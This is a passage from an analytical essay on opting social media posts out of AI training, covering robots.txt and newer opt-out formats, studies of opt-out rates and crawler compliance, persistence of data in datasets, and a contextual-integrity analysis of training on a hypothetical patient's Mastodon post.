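This works on a small server, but Illyes and Thomson give the maximum size of a robots.txt file as 500 kibibytes. Alice's line is 35 characters long, so the file can hold about 14,600 lines like it. On mastodon.social, the file would be full once about one in eighteen of the 266,000 active users wanted something different from the server's default. The file would also publicly list the members who had made a choice and what they chose.

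Headers avoid both problems because the server can send "no" with Alice's pages and "yes" with Dan's. A refusal overrides a permission, so Alice's "no" applies even if robots.txt allows training for the whole site. But Dan's "yes" has no effect if robots.txt refuses training for the whole site, so the administrator has to leave training out of the site-wide rule or add an exception for Dan to the file.

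An opt-out header is harder to apply to conversations because it covers a whole page. If Alice opts out of AI training and Dan, who allows it, answers her question, a page showing both posts still has only one header. The cautious choice is to refuse training for the whole page, which also excludes Dan's answer from the training data.

Open Future (2024) distinguishes location-based opt-outs, which apply to everything at a web address, from unit-based ones, which identify the work itself. All the solutions so far are location-based, so they don't cover copies of a post stored elsewhere. If another fediverse server shows Alice's post at its own address, that server's header and robots.txt file govern the copy. If a researcher saves the post in a dataset, Alice's refusal is lost unless the researcher records it next to the text.

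| Format | Can it record both wishes? | Does Alice's refusal survive copying? |
|---|---|---|
| IETF drafts | Yes, by address or page | No, unless the copier saves it |
| Four-company signal | Yes, by address | No, unless the copier saves it |
| Content Signals | No, it sets one preference for the site | No |
| TDMRep | Yes, but the basic signal refuses all mining | Possibly for photos, not for plain text |
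| RSL | Yes, with separate terms for their pages | No, unless the copier keeps the terms |
| CC signals | Only if their posts are in separate collections | No means of attaching it |
| ai.txt (Li and colleagues) | Yes | No, unless the copier saves it |
| Bluesky's Proposal 0008 | Yes, by account | Yes, if the copy identifies her account |

Alice can attach a refusal to her photos more easily than to her text. TDMRep can put a refusal in a file's metadata, where it stays unless a program strips it out. Most posts are plain text, which, as Illyes and Thomson point out, has no standard place for metadata. Fediverse software could send the refusal in a separate field along with the post, as Mastodon already does with permissions for quoting, and the receiving server could then add the right header to its copy. The IETF drafts allow other ways of attaching preferences, but the fediverse's developers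 would have to agree on the field and build it.

A registry could help with copies that have lost their metadata. It is a database where collectors can look up a work and find its author's preference, wherever the copy came from. Spawning ran one called Do Not Train, but it disappeared after the company apparently stopped operating in the summer of 2025, so collectors can no longer look up the refusals recorded there.

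## Who opts out, and whether crawlers comply

An opt-out signal protects posts only if somebody sends it and collectors act on it. Researchers have studied both, mostly by reading websites' robots.txt files and logging which crawlers obey them on test sites. Few websites refuse AI training, and many of those that do have kept a software company's default setting.

### Opt-outs that come with the software

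In October 2026, Lawenda checked every Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domain on lists drawn mainly from Common Crawl's archive, and reached 3,445,751 sites. A site counted as opting out if, for example, its robots.txt file barred a named AI crawler from the whole site or contained Cloudflare's `ai-train=no`. By this measure, 45,837 sites, or 1.3%, opted out. The rate ranged from 0.70% for German sites to 3.82% for Czech ones.

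A template from one company, Shoptet, accounted for 78% of all Czech opt-outs. Shoptet provides software for online shops and writes their robots.txt files, which by default allow search and disallow AI training. Archived files from 25 shops suggest that Shoptet introduced the AI training opt-out in August or September 2026. If the shops would not have opted out on their own, this single software release raised the Czech opt-out rate from 0.84% to 3.82%.

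| Company | How its opt-out works | Share of its sites with the opt-out |
|---|---|---|
| IdoSell, Polish online shops | On unless the merchant changes it | 95.2% |
| Shoptet, Czech, Slovak and Hungarian shops | On unless the merchant changes it | 60.3% to 67.0%, by country |
| Cloudflare's managed robots.txt | Off until the customer switches it on | 0.32% to 2.09%, by country |
| Squarespace, a website builder | Off until the customer switches it on | 0.19% |

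Lawenda treats such defaults as delegated consent, because the platform makes the choice and most merchants leave it in place. Even the files that looked like an owner's own work were often machine-made. After Lawenda ignored trivial differences such as blank lines, only 0.23% to 0.44% of sites in each country had a unique opt-out file.

Lawenda did not ask owners what they wanted, so the low rates could reflect indifference, ignorance or a wish to appear in chatbots' answers. The evidence about artists is better. In *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024) surveyed 203 artists. More than 97% wanted a way to keep AI crawlers off their sites, but 59% had never heard of robots.txt. Of the 38 who knew about it and had a personal site, 27 had not used it there, most often because they didn't know how.

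The researchers also examined 1,182 artists' websites. Squarespace lets customers refuse AI crawlers with a single button, and 49 of the 293 artists who used the service (17%) had done so. Another host, Carbonmade, disallows GPTBot and CCBot in every customer's robots.txt file, so the sites of all its artists refused both crawlers by default. The paid version of Wix lets customers edit the file, but none of the artists using it had done so.

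Artists probably worry about AI more than most people, and Liu and colleagues recruited respondents through professional networks, so the 97% figure is a poor estimate for the general public. But with a figure that high among artists, it is hard to read the other 83% of the Squarespace artists as consenting to training. Carbonmade's default probably matched artists' wishes better than Squarespace's button did, even though Carbonmade hadn't asked them.

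It is still unclear whether a court would treat a default as the rightholder's own decision. Lawenda suggests that platforms could instead ask each new customer whether to block crawlers, as Cloudflare has done since July 2025 for blocking in its network. Each answer would then at least be an actual decision. Lawenda could not tell how Cloudflare's customers answered, because blocking in the network leaves no trace in the files the study collected.

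### Refusals that Common Crawl misses

Common Crawl's crawler obeys robots.txt, so a site that blocks it rarely enters the archive. If a study of refusals takes its list of domains from the archive, the list therefore omits some of the sites that block crawlers.

Lawenda could measure the gap in Slovakia because the national registry publishes every domain name. Of the reachable sites in a random sample from the registry, 4.30% opted out. The rate was 2.94% among sites on the Common Crawl list and 4.78% among sites missing from it. Sites that block CCBot accounted for the difference. The list understated the Slovak opt-out rate by about a third. It also missed 46 of the 47 sampled sites that used Cloudflare's managed robots.txt file, which blocks CCBot.

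Lawenda concedes that this result is nearly true by definition, since a crawler can't record a site that blocks it. The size of the gap is still useful because Common Crawl is a convenient source for estimating how many site owners object to AI training. Rates in the other four countries are probably too low as well.

Counting robots.txt files also misses sites that block crawlers without listing them in the file. Liu and colleagues visited 10,000 popular websites as an ordinary browser and then again under the names of two Anthropic crawlers. About 14% of the sites (1,433) blocked both crawlers but not the browser, and only 35 of these had a robots.txt rule against the two crawlers.

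### How blocking spread

Restrictions on AI crawlers were rare until 2023. The usual starting point for this history is a 2024 audit by Longpre and colleagues of the websites behind three datasets for training language models. By April 2024, according to *terms.txt* (2026), restrictions covered more than 5% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in such datasets, and over a quarter of those from the most actively maintained sites.

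OpenAI announced GPTBot in August 2023, which gave website operators a name to block. Liu and colleagues followed 40,455 consistently popular sites from October 2022 to October 2024 and found that new rules surged after the announcement, then grew more slowly. By the end, 12% to 14% of the most popular sites and 8% to 10% of the others had rules barring at least one AI crawler completely.

Between August 2023 and October 2024, 484 sites dropped their rules against GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler, many after their owners had signed licensing deals with the company. One was Allrecipes, whose owner first disallowed the crawler and later allowed it. The person who had written there about Tony's peanut butter crème brûlée presumably had no say in either decision.

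News sites have refused AI crawlers far more often than other websites. In *Is Misinformation More Open?*, Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, using ratings from the organisation Media Bias/Fact Check. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones completely disallowed at least one AI crawler, up from 23% in September 2023. The share of misinformation sites that did so was 9.1%.

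| Sites | Date | Share that opt out or shut out an AI crawler | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 million sites in five countries | October 2026 | 0.70% to 3.82%, by country | Lawenda |
| 40,455 consistently popular sites | October 2024 | 8% to 14%, by popularity | Liu and colleagues |
| 131 German sites among the 10,000 most popular worldwide | October 2026 | 31.3% | Lawenda |
| Reputable news sites with a robots.txt file | May 2025 | 60.0% | Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues |
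| Misinformation sites with a robots.txt file | May 2025 | 9.1% | Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues |

The measured share of sites that block AI crawlers thus depends heavily on which sites are sampled. The claim that "most publishers block AI" can be true while almost every website stays open. Young technology companies are not necessarily keen to refuse either. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) examined 569 startups' websites on 7 October 2026 and found that 467 named no AI crawler in robots.txt.

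Newer opt-out formats have not displaced robots.txt. *From robots.txt to ai.txt*, a survey of about four million domains by Hoffmann, Goergens and colleagues, found that robots.txt was still the dominant way to give crawlers instructions. In Lawenda's data, TDMRep, one of the newer formats, was the main signal for fewer than 2% of opt-outs in every country.

### What the news gap may do to training data

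Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues worry that models will learn from a growing proportion of misinformation if reputable sites block crawlers and misinformation sites don't. The danger is plausible, but their own blocking test weakens it somewhat, because it shows that misinformation sites are less open than their robots.txt files suggest. When they requested home pages using the name of Anthropic's ClaudeBot, 24.8% of the reputable sites and 25.6% of the misinformation sites refused. Under another Anthropic name, anthropic-ai, the shares were 18.0% and 10.2%.

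The researchers also did not examine any training data. Developers can filter out sites they distrust and buy licences for news they want, so differences between sites' robots.txt files do not necessarily affect what a model learns. They are more likely to do so when a developer honours every refusal and can't afford many licences.

### Crawlers that obeyed, and crawlers that did not

Liu and colleagues built two small websites to test whether AI crawlers comply with opt-outs. One site's robots.txt file barred all crawlers, and the other's barred AI crawlers by name. Nine AI crawlers visited unprompted between September 2024 and March 2025. Seven complied, including GPTBot, ClaudeBot, CCBot and Meta's crawler. Bytespider, which belongs to TikTok's owner ByteDance, read the file but crawled the site anyway. ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages to answer people's questions, visited once without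 reading the file.

AI assistants complied much less when they used other companies' crawlers. In November 2024 the researchers asked ChatGPT and Meta's assistant to open the test pages, and both companies' own crawlers read robots.txt and did not fetch the pages. The researchers then tested apps from ChatGPT's app store, which fetched pages through 23 third-party crawlers. Only one of these reliably obeyed robots.txt, and 20 never requested it.

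Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues report that a larger 2025 study by Kim and colleagues found moderate compliance among AI bots. Kim's team tried three versions of a robots.txt file and found that bots complied less as the instructions became stricter. Bots that collect data for search engine optimisation complied most, AI bots came in between, and search engine crawlers were among the least compliant. This is discouraging for people who want to opt out of AI training, because telling a bot to fetch nothing is about as strict as an instruction can be.

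These tests work best for crawlers that give their real names. Liu and colleagues identified visitors by name and internet address, so they would have missed disobedience by a crawler disguised as an ordinary browser. Tests can also blame the wrong crawler, because an unknown scraper can call itself GPTBot. Kim's team attributed some apparent disobedience to such impostors.

The two test sites were also nearly empty and contained little that a company would want. ClaudeBot's compliance there shows that it could follow a robots.txt file during those six months, but doesn't establish whether Anthropic ignored Reddit's file, as Reddit alleges.

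### When a person sends the crawler

The newest measurements, in *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026), cover AI assistants. From September to November 2026, the researchers asked AI services about pages on websites the team controlled and logged the requests that arrived. Anthropic's fetcher made 99.9% of its page requests within an hour after reading robots.txt. The researchers saw no request for the file from OpenAI's fetcher, and none they could attribute to xAI's.

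The robots.txt files allowed every crawler, so the experiment didn't test whether crawlers obey a refusal. But a program that never reads the file can't follow it. xAI's fetcher would also be hard to block by other means, because it presented itself as an ordinary browser and sent requests from more than a thousand networks.

OpenAI's practice may have changed since Liu and colleagues saw ChatGPT obey a refusal in 2024, though the comparison isn't exact because Chen and colleagues ran their logged tests through OpenAI's API. OpenAI now says in its documentation that because a person starts these requests, "robots.txt rules may not apply". This argument is reasonable up to a point, since someone who asks an assistant to open a page could have opened it in a browser, and robots.txt has never applied to human readers.

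Chen and colleagues found that when an assistant fetches a page for one user, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI keep the page and use it to answer other users' questions. After a page changed, answers could reflect the old version for 30 minutes to a day or more. If Alice edits a public post to remove her daughter's name, an assistant may still repeat the name to a stranger that evening.

Liu and colleagues point out that text fetched to answer a question could also end up in a training set if a company trains on its users' conversations, as OpenAI has done with ChatGPT conversations.

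### Why a later refusal fails

Crawlers that comply with opt-outs don't help much if someone has already made a dataset. In *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025) studied CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion image addresses and captions extracted from Common Crawl. Like LAION's dataset, it links to images but doesn't contain them. People had downloaded it more than two million times by July 2025.

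Lee and colleagues checked the current robots.txt files of the 50 largest sources of images in an English-language sample. More than 538,000 images came from hosts that disallow GPTBot entirely, and almost 314,000 came from hosts that do the same for CCBot. The collection still links to all of these images.

A download script doesn't use the name GPTBot or CCBot, so robots.txt rules against those crawlers don't apply to it. It falls under the host's rules for all other visitors, if there are any. Among images whose hosts had such rules, only 3.9% came from hosts that blocked those visitors from the entire site. A student who downloads CommonPool to train an image generator can therefore comply with robots.txt and still collect pictures from hosts that block every AI company's crawler by name.

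Lee and colleagues suspect that the hosts began blocking CCBot after it had archived their pages. That probably explains some cases, but in others the host might have blocked CCBot all along. Common Crawl read the web page on which a picture appeared, while the researchers checked the robots.txt file of the host that stores the picture. These are often different sites, and a host's block doesn't apply to pages on other sites that link to its pictures.

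A website's opt-out can also fail when its images are stored elsewhere. Suppose Alice's server keeps its members' photos with a storage company, as many websites do. Her administrator refuses AI crawlers in the server's robots.txt file, but the image address in the dataset belongs to the storage company. A conscientious downloader would check the storage company's robots.txt file and find nothing about Alice's server. Lee and colleagues recommend that dataset makers also publish the address of the page where they found each image, and warn dataset users that nobody has settled the question of consent for them.

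To respect owners' wishes, a collector would have to look in several more places. Lee and colleagues found copyright notices in captions, in the pictures and in the files' metadata, with very little overlap. They estimate that about 122 million English-language entries in CommonPool have some kind of notice. A notice gives a collector a reason to check before using the picture, though it isn't a refusal of training.

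*Somesite I Used to Crawl*, Luo's slide presentation of the study by Liu and colleagues, lists "No Take-Backs" among the failings of both robots.txt and active blocking, since neither can retract data already collected. Deletion is a partial exception for pictures, because anyone who has only the link cannot download a photo that its owner has taken down. Of 12.8 million addresses in one portion of CommonPool, only about 9.8 million still led to a downloadable image, though some of the rest had probably moved or failed for technical reasons. Deletion does not protect text posts in the same way, because datasets of them contain the posts themselves.

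### Websites and individual posts

All of these studies measured websites, so their results may not carry over to individual posts. A blog with twelve readers and a platform with millions of members each count as one site. If a large platform started refusing AI crawlers, the percentage of sites that refuse would hardly change, although the refusal might cover billions more posts. Breuer and colleagues counted Mastodon servers with written rules about research or scraping, which are separate from the crawler instructions in the servers' robots.txt files.

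Most people who post on social media cannot change the platform's opt-out setting. They are in the same position as a customer who writes a review on a Shoptet shop, where the merchant can log in and change the setting but the customer cannot. Five of the artists in the survey by Liu and colleagues said they controlled robots.txt on their own websites but also posted on platforms where they didn't.

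The effect of defaults seems the finding most likely to apply to social media, although people who post for friends may care about different things from people who run shops. If Bluesky added an AI training opt-out that its 44.8 million users had to turn on, and they did so at the highest rate Lawenda found for such settings, about 940,000 would refuse training. If the opt-out were on by default and users kept it on at the lowest rate found for default opt-outs, about 27 million would.

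## Whether training on posts violates contextual integrity

Few people who post have said whether they object to AI training, so opt-out counts can't show whether training wrongs them. The theory of contextual integrity provides a way to judge training without stated preferences, by comparing what happens to a post with the norms of the setting in which its author shared it.

In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum used the theory of contextual integrity to explain what is wrong with surveillance in public, where people are not keeping anything secret. According to *The danger of contextual integrity*, it has since become one of the dominant theories of privacy, perhaps the most dominant, among policy-minded scholars in law and computer science.

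### The five values

In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum (2019) defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information. A flow is appropriate if it conforms to the norms of its context. Nissenbaum rejects the common definitions of privacy as secrecy or as control over information about oneself. People regularly tell each other personal things, and there is nothing wrong with that.

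In contextual integrity, a context is an area of social life, such as healthcare, education or family life, with its own roles, purposes and expectations. Mastodon is not a context in this sense. Nissenbaum (2015) argues in *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy* against treating a technical platform or a business model as the context, because companies' own practices would then determine what users may expect of them.

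Describing an information flow takes five values: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle (the condition under which it passes). When someone applies for a mortgage, a credit bureau (sender) gives a bank (recipient) the applicant's (subject) credit history (type) because the applicant has signed a waiver (transmission principle). Consent is only one possible transmission principle; others include confidentiality, payment, a judge's warrant and reciprocity. A street camera removes reciprocity because passers-by can no longer see who is watching them.

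If a new practice departs from settled norms, Nissenbaum presumptively favors keeping the norms, because they probably reflect a compromise among many interests. She concedes that critics may find this naive, since some norms survive only because they suit powerful people. Defenders of the new practice can overturn the presumption by showing that it better serves the interests of the people affected, moral and political values such as fairness and freedom, and the purposes of the context.

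Medical confidentiality illustrates the last of these. Patients who fear exposure may lie to their doctors or stay away, which endangers other people's health as well as their own. But the purposes of healthcare can also be a reason to share information against a patient's wishes, as when a doctor reports a contagious disease to health officials.

### One post about an illness

Suppose Alice has lupus, a chronic illness that can cause joint pain and rashes. On a small Mastodon server, where she mostly talks to other people with long-term illnesses, she writes that her joints ache again, that an afternoon in the sun has brought the rash back, and that she still hasn't told her manager. She doesn't name the disease. She makes the post "quiet public", which keeps it out of Mastodon's search but lets anyone with the link open it.

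The table follows the post through six flows. Bold type marks each value that differs from the first row.

| What happens | Sender | Recipient | Subject | Type of information | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A follower reads it | Alice | A fellow patient | Alice | Her symptoms and worries | Shared in a conversation the reader can join |
| A search engine indexes it | **Her server** | **A search company, then anyone who searches** | Alice | Her symptoms and worries | **Findable by keyword, with a link back** |
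| A researcher counts it | **Her server** | **A researcher** | **One of thousands of unnamed authors** | **One more post about joint pain** | **Published only as part of a total** |
| A model trains on it | **A dataset builder** | **An AI developer** | Alice | Her symptoms and worries | **Copied without asking, and kept if she deletes it** |
| The model repeats it | **The developer, through a chatbot** | **Any user** | Alice, if anything identifies her | Her symptoms and worries | **Given in answer to a question, without the conversation around it** |
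| A model infers her illness | **The developer, through a chatbot** | **Her manager** | Alice | **A diagnosis she never gave** | **Worked out without her knowledge** |

The number of changed values is a poor measure of how bad a flow is. The researcher's count changes all five values but is probably the least troubling of the new flows, because nobody can identify Alice from a total. However, the researcher must collect the post before counting it, and that step looks much more like what the AI developer does.

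Indexing and training can be harder to tell apart than they appear in the table. A company that runs both a search engine and a chatbot could fetch Alice's page once and use it for both. The sender, recipient, subject and type of information would be the same, and only the use would differ. Nissenbaum reports that a collaborator, Anupam Datta, has urged her to add use as a value, and that she is "increasingly persuaded". AI training seems a good reason to add it. Otherwise the purpose has to be included in the transmission principle, as it is for the search engine here.

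Keeping Alice's illness post out of training data would not prevent the inference in the last row. Her manager could paste some of her other posts into a chatbot that had never trained on this one and ask what might be wrong with her. Training on the illness post might very slightly help a model recognise the same illness in somebody else.

Nissenbaum describes this pattern with older examples. Analysts find regularities in data about one group and use them to learn about people outside it. The retailer Target used purchase records to work out which of its customers were pregnant. Customers who accepted that a shop knew their purchases were shocked that it could also infer pregnancy from them. Nissenbaum argues that a company's right to hold purchase records does not entitle it to what it can infer from them. If the norms of medicine restrict who may learn a diagnosis, inferring the diagnosis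 from other data does not excuse a company from those norms.

### "Already public"

The simplest defence of collecting Alice's post is that it was already public. Researchers relied on this argument long before chatbots. In 2008 a team released data from the Facebook profiles of a whole class of first-year students at an American university, without naming the university. Zimmer (2010) describes in *But the data is already public* how he traced the data to Harvard within days, using only the project's public codebook and the researchers' remarks.

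The project's leader, Jason Kaufman, answered that almost everything in the dataset was on Facebook. He compared the work to sitting in a public square and taking notes on the people there, which doesn't require anyone's consent.

Zimmer replies that the research assistants who downloaded the profiles came from the students' own university, so they could probably open pages that students had restricted to people there. "Available on Facebook" meant available to those assistants, and the release made the information available to outsiders. Zimmer also rejects the comparison with a public square, where an observer sees only the people who happen to pass and can note only what is visible. The Facebook team started from a list of 1,640 students, opened the profiles of 1,446, and planned to return every year. It recorded information including political views and sexual interests.

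Only the second reply applies fully to Alice. If she had posted to followers only and one of them had passed the text to a dataset builder, her case would closely resemble the restricted Facebook profiles. But "quiet public" lets anyone with the link read her post, so a crawler bypasses no restriction. Unlike a stranger who comes across the post, though, the crawler's operator can copy everything she has written publicly and keep it. Nissenbaum makes the same point about a supermarket, where ten shoppers glancing into someone's trolley on ten different days are not equivalent to one company recording its contents every time.

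Kaufman also asked what a hacker would want with the students' information. Zimmer objects that Kaufman counts only tangible harm. In his view, taking personal information out of its intended setting and putting it in a database for outsiders is an affront to people's dignity, even if nobody misuses it. People who think privacy matters only when somebody suffers tangible harm will reject this view and find the case against training on Alice's post much weaker.

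Researchers in Denmark released data on nearly 70,000 users of the dating site OkCupid, including their usernames and answers to intimate questions, and claimed that the data was already public. Zimmer (2018), in *Addressing Conceptual Gaps in Big Data Research Ethics*, uses contextual integrity to answer this claim.

Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022) apply the argument to language models in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, writing that "publicly accessible does not mean public-intended". People sometimes make posts public by mistake, publish other people's secrets, or later delete what they wrote, and a model trained on that text can preserve it. A model can also make text searchable in ways the writer never planned. They conclude that developers should train language models only on text that people explicitly meant for public use.

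Brown and colleagues also doubt that consent from individual authors would be enough. They argue that everyone who holds a piece of information would have to agree to its release, and that even experts only partly understand the risks. Suppose Dan replies to Alice, "Sorry the lupus is back." Alice refuses AI training and the developer drops her post, but Dan allows training. His reply stays in, and it contains the diagnosis she had carefully left out. Applied strictly, a requirement that everyone agree would make almost any conversation about a named person unusable, but the example does show that opting out can't fully protect an author.

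The recommendation disadvantages people who want a wide audience. In a post for a research-ethics project, Zimmer (2018) warns that a blanket rule against quoting tweets could be paternalistic, because it would ignore users who had carefully written for the public. Dan's guides to repairing sewing machines, for example, are meant for any stranger with a broken one, so treating them like Alice's post would go against his intentions.

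### What people expect

Training on public posts can breach a norm only if there is one, and it is debatable whether one exists. In the fediverse, few servers had published any rule about collection, and people in the dispute over Maven disagreed about what counted as scraping. Nissenbaum accepts that explicit norms cover only a fraction of everyday information flows. A courtroom, for example, has detailed rules about who may say what to whom, while a party has hardly any. Some new practices disturb people because they were previously impossible, so nobody had needed a rule for them.

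Surveys give some indication of what users would accept. In an early study of Twitter users, Fiesler and Proferes (2018) found that few had known researchers could use their public tweets and that most thought researchers should not do so without consent. Their answers varied with who was doing the research and what it was about, much as Nissenbaum would predict.

*The 7th PrivaCI report* (Engelmann and Shvartzshnaider, 2025) summarises the results of a newer survey, which Frederic Gerdon presented at a symposium on contextual integrity. The survey asked 1,682 people in Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom about using data, including social media data, for the public's benefit. It varied who would receive the data (university researchers, researchers at an internet company or public agencies) and the condition (opt-in, opt-out or review by an ethics board). Germans were markedly reluctant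 to share data under some conditions. British respondents were mostly negative and wanted more control.

The survey did not ask about AI training, and its respondents came from an online panel, not a random sample. People who hesitate over research for the public good would probably be no more comfortable with commercial training, but that is a guess. At the same symposium, Bilgesu Sumer said that people who deliberately post in public do not expect anyone to train AI on their posts. This is plausible, but it was a remark in a discussion, not a survey result.

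The Cologne judges thought that Meta's 2024 announcement had helped change what Facebook users could expect. But people can expect a practice without accepting it. In a district with many bicycle thefts, people expect to lose a bicycle eventually, even though no norm permits theft. If expectation were the same as acceptance, a company could create a norm simply by announcing a practice and continuing it.

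Better notices would not make consent to AI training fully informed. Nissenbaum (2011) argues in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* that the notice-and-consent model wrongly assumes people can understand every fact relevant to their choice when they make it. Someone agreeing to AI training would have to foresee what future models will be able to infer from a post, which not even the developer knows.

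The lack of a settled norm weakens the presumption against training but doesn't make training acceptable. Nissenbaum came to accept that many new flows have no earlier practice to compare them with. In such cases, she suggests specifying the flow's five parameters and then assessing interests, values and purposes directly.

### Common mistakes in applying the theory

Machine learning researchers often cite contextual integrity without making that assessment. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Contextual Integrity is Inadequately Applied to Language Models*, examined nine papers against Nissenbaum's four main theses. Those papers mostly test whether chatbots and AI agents handle personal information properly when people use them, not whether developers should have trained on it. But the four theses can also be used to check the illness example.

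| Criterion | Papers that met it | Does the illness example meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy means appropriate flow, not secrecy or using as little data as possible | 1 of 9 | Yes. A fellow patient may read a very sensitive post |
| The norms come from a social context | 0 of 9 | Partly. Mutual support among patients is a context, but its norm about training is uncertain |
| The description gives all five values, with people in their social roles | 7 of 9 | Mostly. "Any user" is not a role |
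| An ethical assessment tests whether the norms and the new flow are legitimate | 0 of 9 | Not yet |

The papers failed the second criterion by substituting laws or people's preferences for norms. Some used laws such as HIPAA, the American health privacy act. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu reply that taking a stranger's photograph on a train can be legal and still violate that person's privacy. Other papers asked people which information flows they found acceptable. Their answers are a reasonable starting point, but a majority may dislike a flow that serves everyone, such as a doctor's report of an infectious disease. The surveys of social media users can likewise show that people object to a practice, but someone still has to judge whether the objection should prevail.

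Asking a chatbot whether Alice's post may go into a dataset would not help, because models' answers to such questions can change if someone rewords the question or reorders the options. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu found that none of the nine papers had accounted for either effect.

People know roughly what a doctor, a friend or an employer may do with news of an illness, because each has a role. The "any user" in the example could be any of them, since the model is general-purpose. If it repeats Alice's post, nobody can say in advance which norms should govern the flow.

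### Whether the model carries anything about Alice

A developer might answer that training transmits nothing about Alice, because the model learns how people describe joint pain without learning that she has it. If so, the flow from dataset to model contains no personal information, and the theory doesn't apply to it.

This reply doesn't cover the copying that happens before training, when a dataset builder and a developer each obtain Alice's full post, perhaps with her username. Nissenbaum defines a flow as the passage of information or data from one party to another, so these transfers are flows even if no employee reads the post.

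For training itself, computer scientists have a precise way of saying that a model reveals little about any one record. Brown and colleagues give the definition of this guarantee, called differential privacy:

```
Pr[A(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) in S]
```

Here D and D′ are two datasets that differ in a single record, A is the training procedure, and S is any set of models that A might produce. The smaller ε is, the less difference one record can make. If ε is 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so including Alice's post can make any outcome at most about 11% more likely than leaving it out.

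The strength of the guarantee depends on what counts as a record. If each copy of a post counts as one, and forty fediverse servers hold Alice's post, the limit for all forty together is 40 × 0.1 = 4. Since e^4 is about 55, an outcome could become 55 times more likely, which is a very weak guarantee. Removing duplicates would help, but neither that nor treating everything Alice has written as one record would cover Dan's reply, which reveals the same secret in different words. Ordinary training has no such limit.

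Without a guarantee, it matters how often models repeat what they have learned. Researchers extracted personal details from GPT-2, which shows that the problem exists, but that model is too old to show how common it is today. Newer evidence comes from the Munich case about song lyrics, where the court found in November 2025 that OpenAI's models had memorised well-known lyrics and could reproduce them in answer to simple requests.

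Alice's post appears on a few dozen web pages at most, far fewer than famous lyrics do. This supports the Cologne judges' view that an isolated detail will probably get lost in an enormous dataset. But Brown and colleagues report that models are especially likely to memorise unusual text, which is also more likely to be private. The chance that a chatbot will recite Alice's post is probably very small, but nobody can quantify it for her.

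A chatbot can also repeat the post without having memorised it or even been trained on it, because some AI assistants reuse pages they fetched for one user when answering others. Someone who asks about sun and joint pain could receive Alice's words this way.

Nissenbaum identifies a gap in her theory that may favour the developer. Norms apply to information that means something to people, such as a diagnosis or an address. They do not cover what she calls data primitives, such as the electrical pulse from a mouse click, which acquires meaning only when somebody interprets it as a purchase or a search for a disease. A tiny adjustment to one of a model's weights seems similar, because nobody could read it and learn that a particular person is ill. If the comparison holds, the theory gives little basis for objecting to the adjustment itself, and the case against training has to rest on the copying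 beforehand and on what the model can produce afterwards.

### Whether the benefits justify the flow

Even a clear breach can be justified, so the remaining step is the assessment that all nine papers left out.

The model's users may gain the most. Somebody with an unexplained rash might get a more helpful answer from a chatbot trained on patients' posts as well as textbooks. The developer gains a better product. Alice bears a small risk of exposure and gets the same benefits she would have if the developer had skipped her post.

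One post makes almost no difference to a large model, so the developer can argue that including Alice's post hardly harms her, and Alice can argue that excluding it would hardly affect the developer. It is better to compare training with all such posts and training without them. The general benefits of chatbots don't settle that comparison, because a chatbot might be almost as useful without the personal posts that people had tried to keep out of search. The Apertus team left out text from websites that refused and still produced a language model.

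Fairness favours Alice, because the people who bear the risk had no part in the decision. But other values favour the developer. Nissenbaum notes that companies defend this kind of analysis by invoking free speech and the rights to think, reason and do research. These claims are serious, and they are strongest when someone studies public debate. They are weaker when a company wants a stranger's account of her rash, though a medical researcher might have very good reasons to want it.

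Under contextual integrity, it also matters whether training serves the purposes of the context. People with long illnesses talk to one another for comfort and practical advice, and both depend on candour. If they think a chatbot may pass on what they write, some will write less or move to closed groups, where newly diagnosed people won't find them. The European Data Protection Board and the judge in Reddit's New York case took similar worries seriously. However, none of the surveys measured whether AI training has this effect, and a chatbot that helps sick people understand their symptoms would serve part of the same purpose.

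The comparison with infectious disease reporting only partly supports the developer. Society accepts that doctors may report a diagnosis against a patient's wishes, but they report it to health officials who have a specific task. A general-purpose model has no particular recipient or task. A hospital that trained a model to detect lupus earlier, supervised by an ethics board, could make the comparison far more convincingly.

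Nissenbaum prefers to try adjusting a data flow before banning it, for example by limiting who receives the data or requiring audits. Developers could train on ordinary public posts and leave out quiet-public ones. Fediverse software already records the difference in a post's address fields, but a crawler that copies only the web page may not capture it.

By this assessment, training a general chatbot on Alice's post is hard to justify, mainly because the developer gains so little from it. Training on Dan's repair guides is easy to justify, because he wrote them for strangers with broken sewing machines and a chatbot that passes on his advice helps the same people. A crawler can fetch Alice's post as easily as Dan's guides, so a developer who wants to treat them differently needs to consider more than whether a page is public.

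## Arguments for and against making preferences binding

A developer who thinks Alice's post about her illness doesn't belong in a training set can leave it out. Lawmakers have to decide what to require of developers who disagree, or who never look at the post. If preferences were binding, a collector that ignored a refusal could face a lawsuit, a fine or an order to delete the data. European copyright law already works roughly like this for commercial data mining, but only if the post is original enough for copyright and the refusal is machine-readable.

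### Saying no, and having to keep saying it

A company shows a user little respect if it trains on her post when it can easily find out that she has refused AI training. In *The Great Scrape* (2025), the American law professors Solove and Hartzog argue that people who let strangers see a post have not agreed to every use of it. Some participants in the studies they cite wanted to share data on social media but were reluctant to let others download or modify it.

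A developer can reply that authors have never had a veto over what others do with their published writing. A journalist, for example, may quote a politician's post even if the politician objects. That is a good reason not to let people refuse every use, but a weaker reason to ignore a refusal of training like Alice's, because she isn't trying to stop anyone from reading her posts or criticising her.

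Opting out can also be a lot of work. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which uses social media comments to track harms from AI, includes a comment from someone who had only just learned that an AI company had been training on their posts for two years. Another person tried to keep their messages out of training, and the company asked for screenshots showing that its models had their personal information. Hutiri and colleagues point out that nobody can opt out every copy of a work, or opt out of every AI system.

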